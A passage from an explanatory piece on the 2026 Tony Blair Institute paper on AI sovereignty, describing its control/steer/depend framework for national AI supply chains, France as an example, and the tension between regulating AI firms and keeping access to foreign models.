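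He and four co-authors developed this idea in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, the January 2026 paper from the Tony Blair Institute. The United States and China together control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, so the authors thought that most countries could not build everything themselves. They defined sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices while relying on others. For each part of the AI supply chain, from energy and chips to applications, a government can choose among three approaches:

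- **Control:** own or directly command systems that are too important to leave to others.
- **Steer:** influence systems it does not own, through regulation, purchasing and technical standards.
- **Depend:** rely on foreign suppliers, preferably on negotiated terms and with alternatives available.

France combines all three. It controls some of its computing power through public supercomputers such as Jean Zay. It steers cloud companies through a security certificate for services that handle sensitive data, and its privacy regulator enforces European data law. It still depends on foreign chips and on multinational cloud providers.

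The framework is useful because it replaces a vague ambition with a series of smaller decisions, but it is less helpful when those decisions conflict. Reynolds worried in December 2026 that if Britain used a law to steer AI companies, it might lose access to the models it depends on. Mökander and his co-authors had warned that countries whose rules differ sharply from those of the major AI powers could face this problem. They advised governments to negotiate access for several years at a time, with guarantees against interruption, and to join with neighbouring or allied countries to get better terms. A country with little to offer in return may struggle to get such guarantees.
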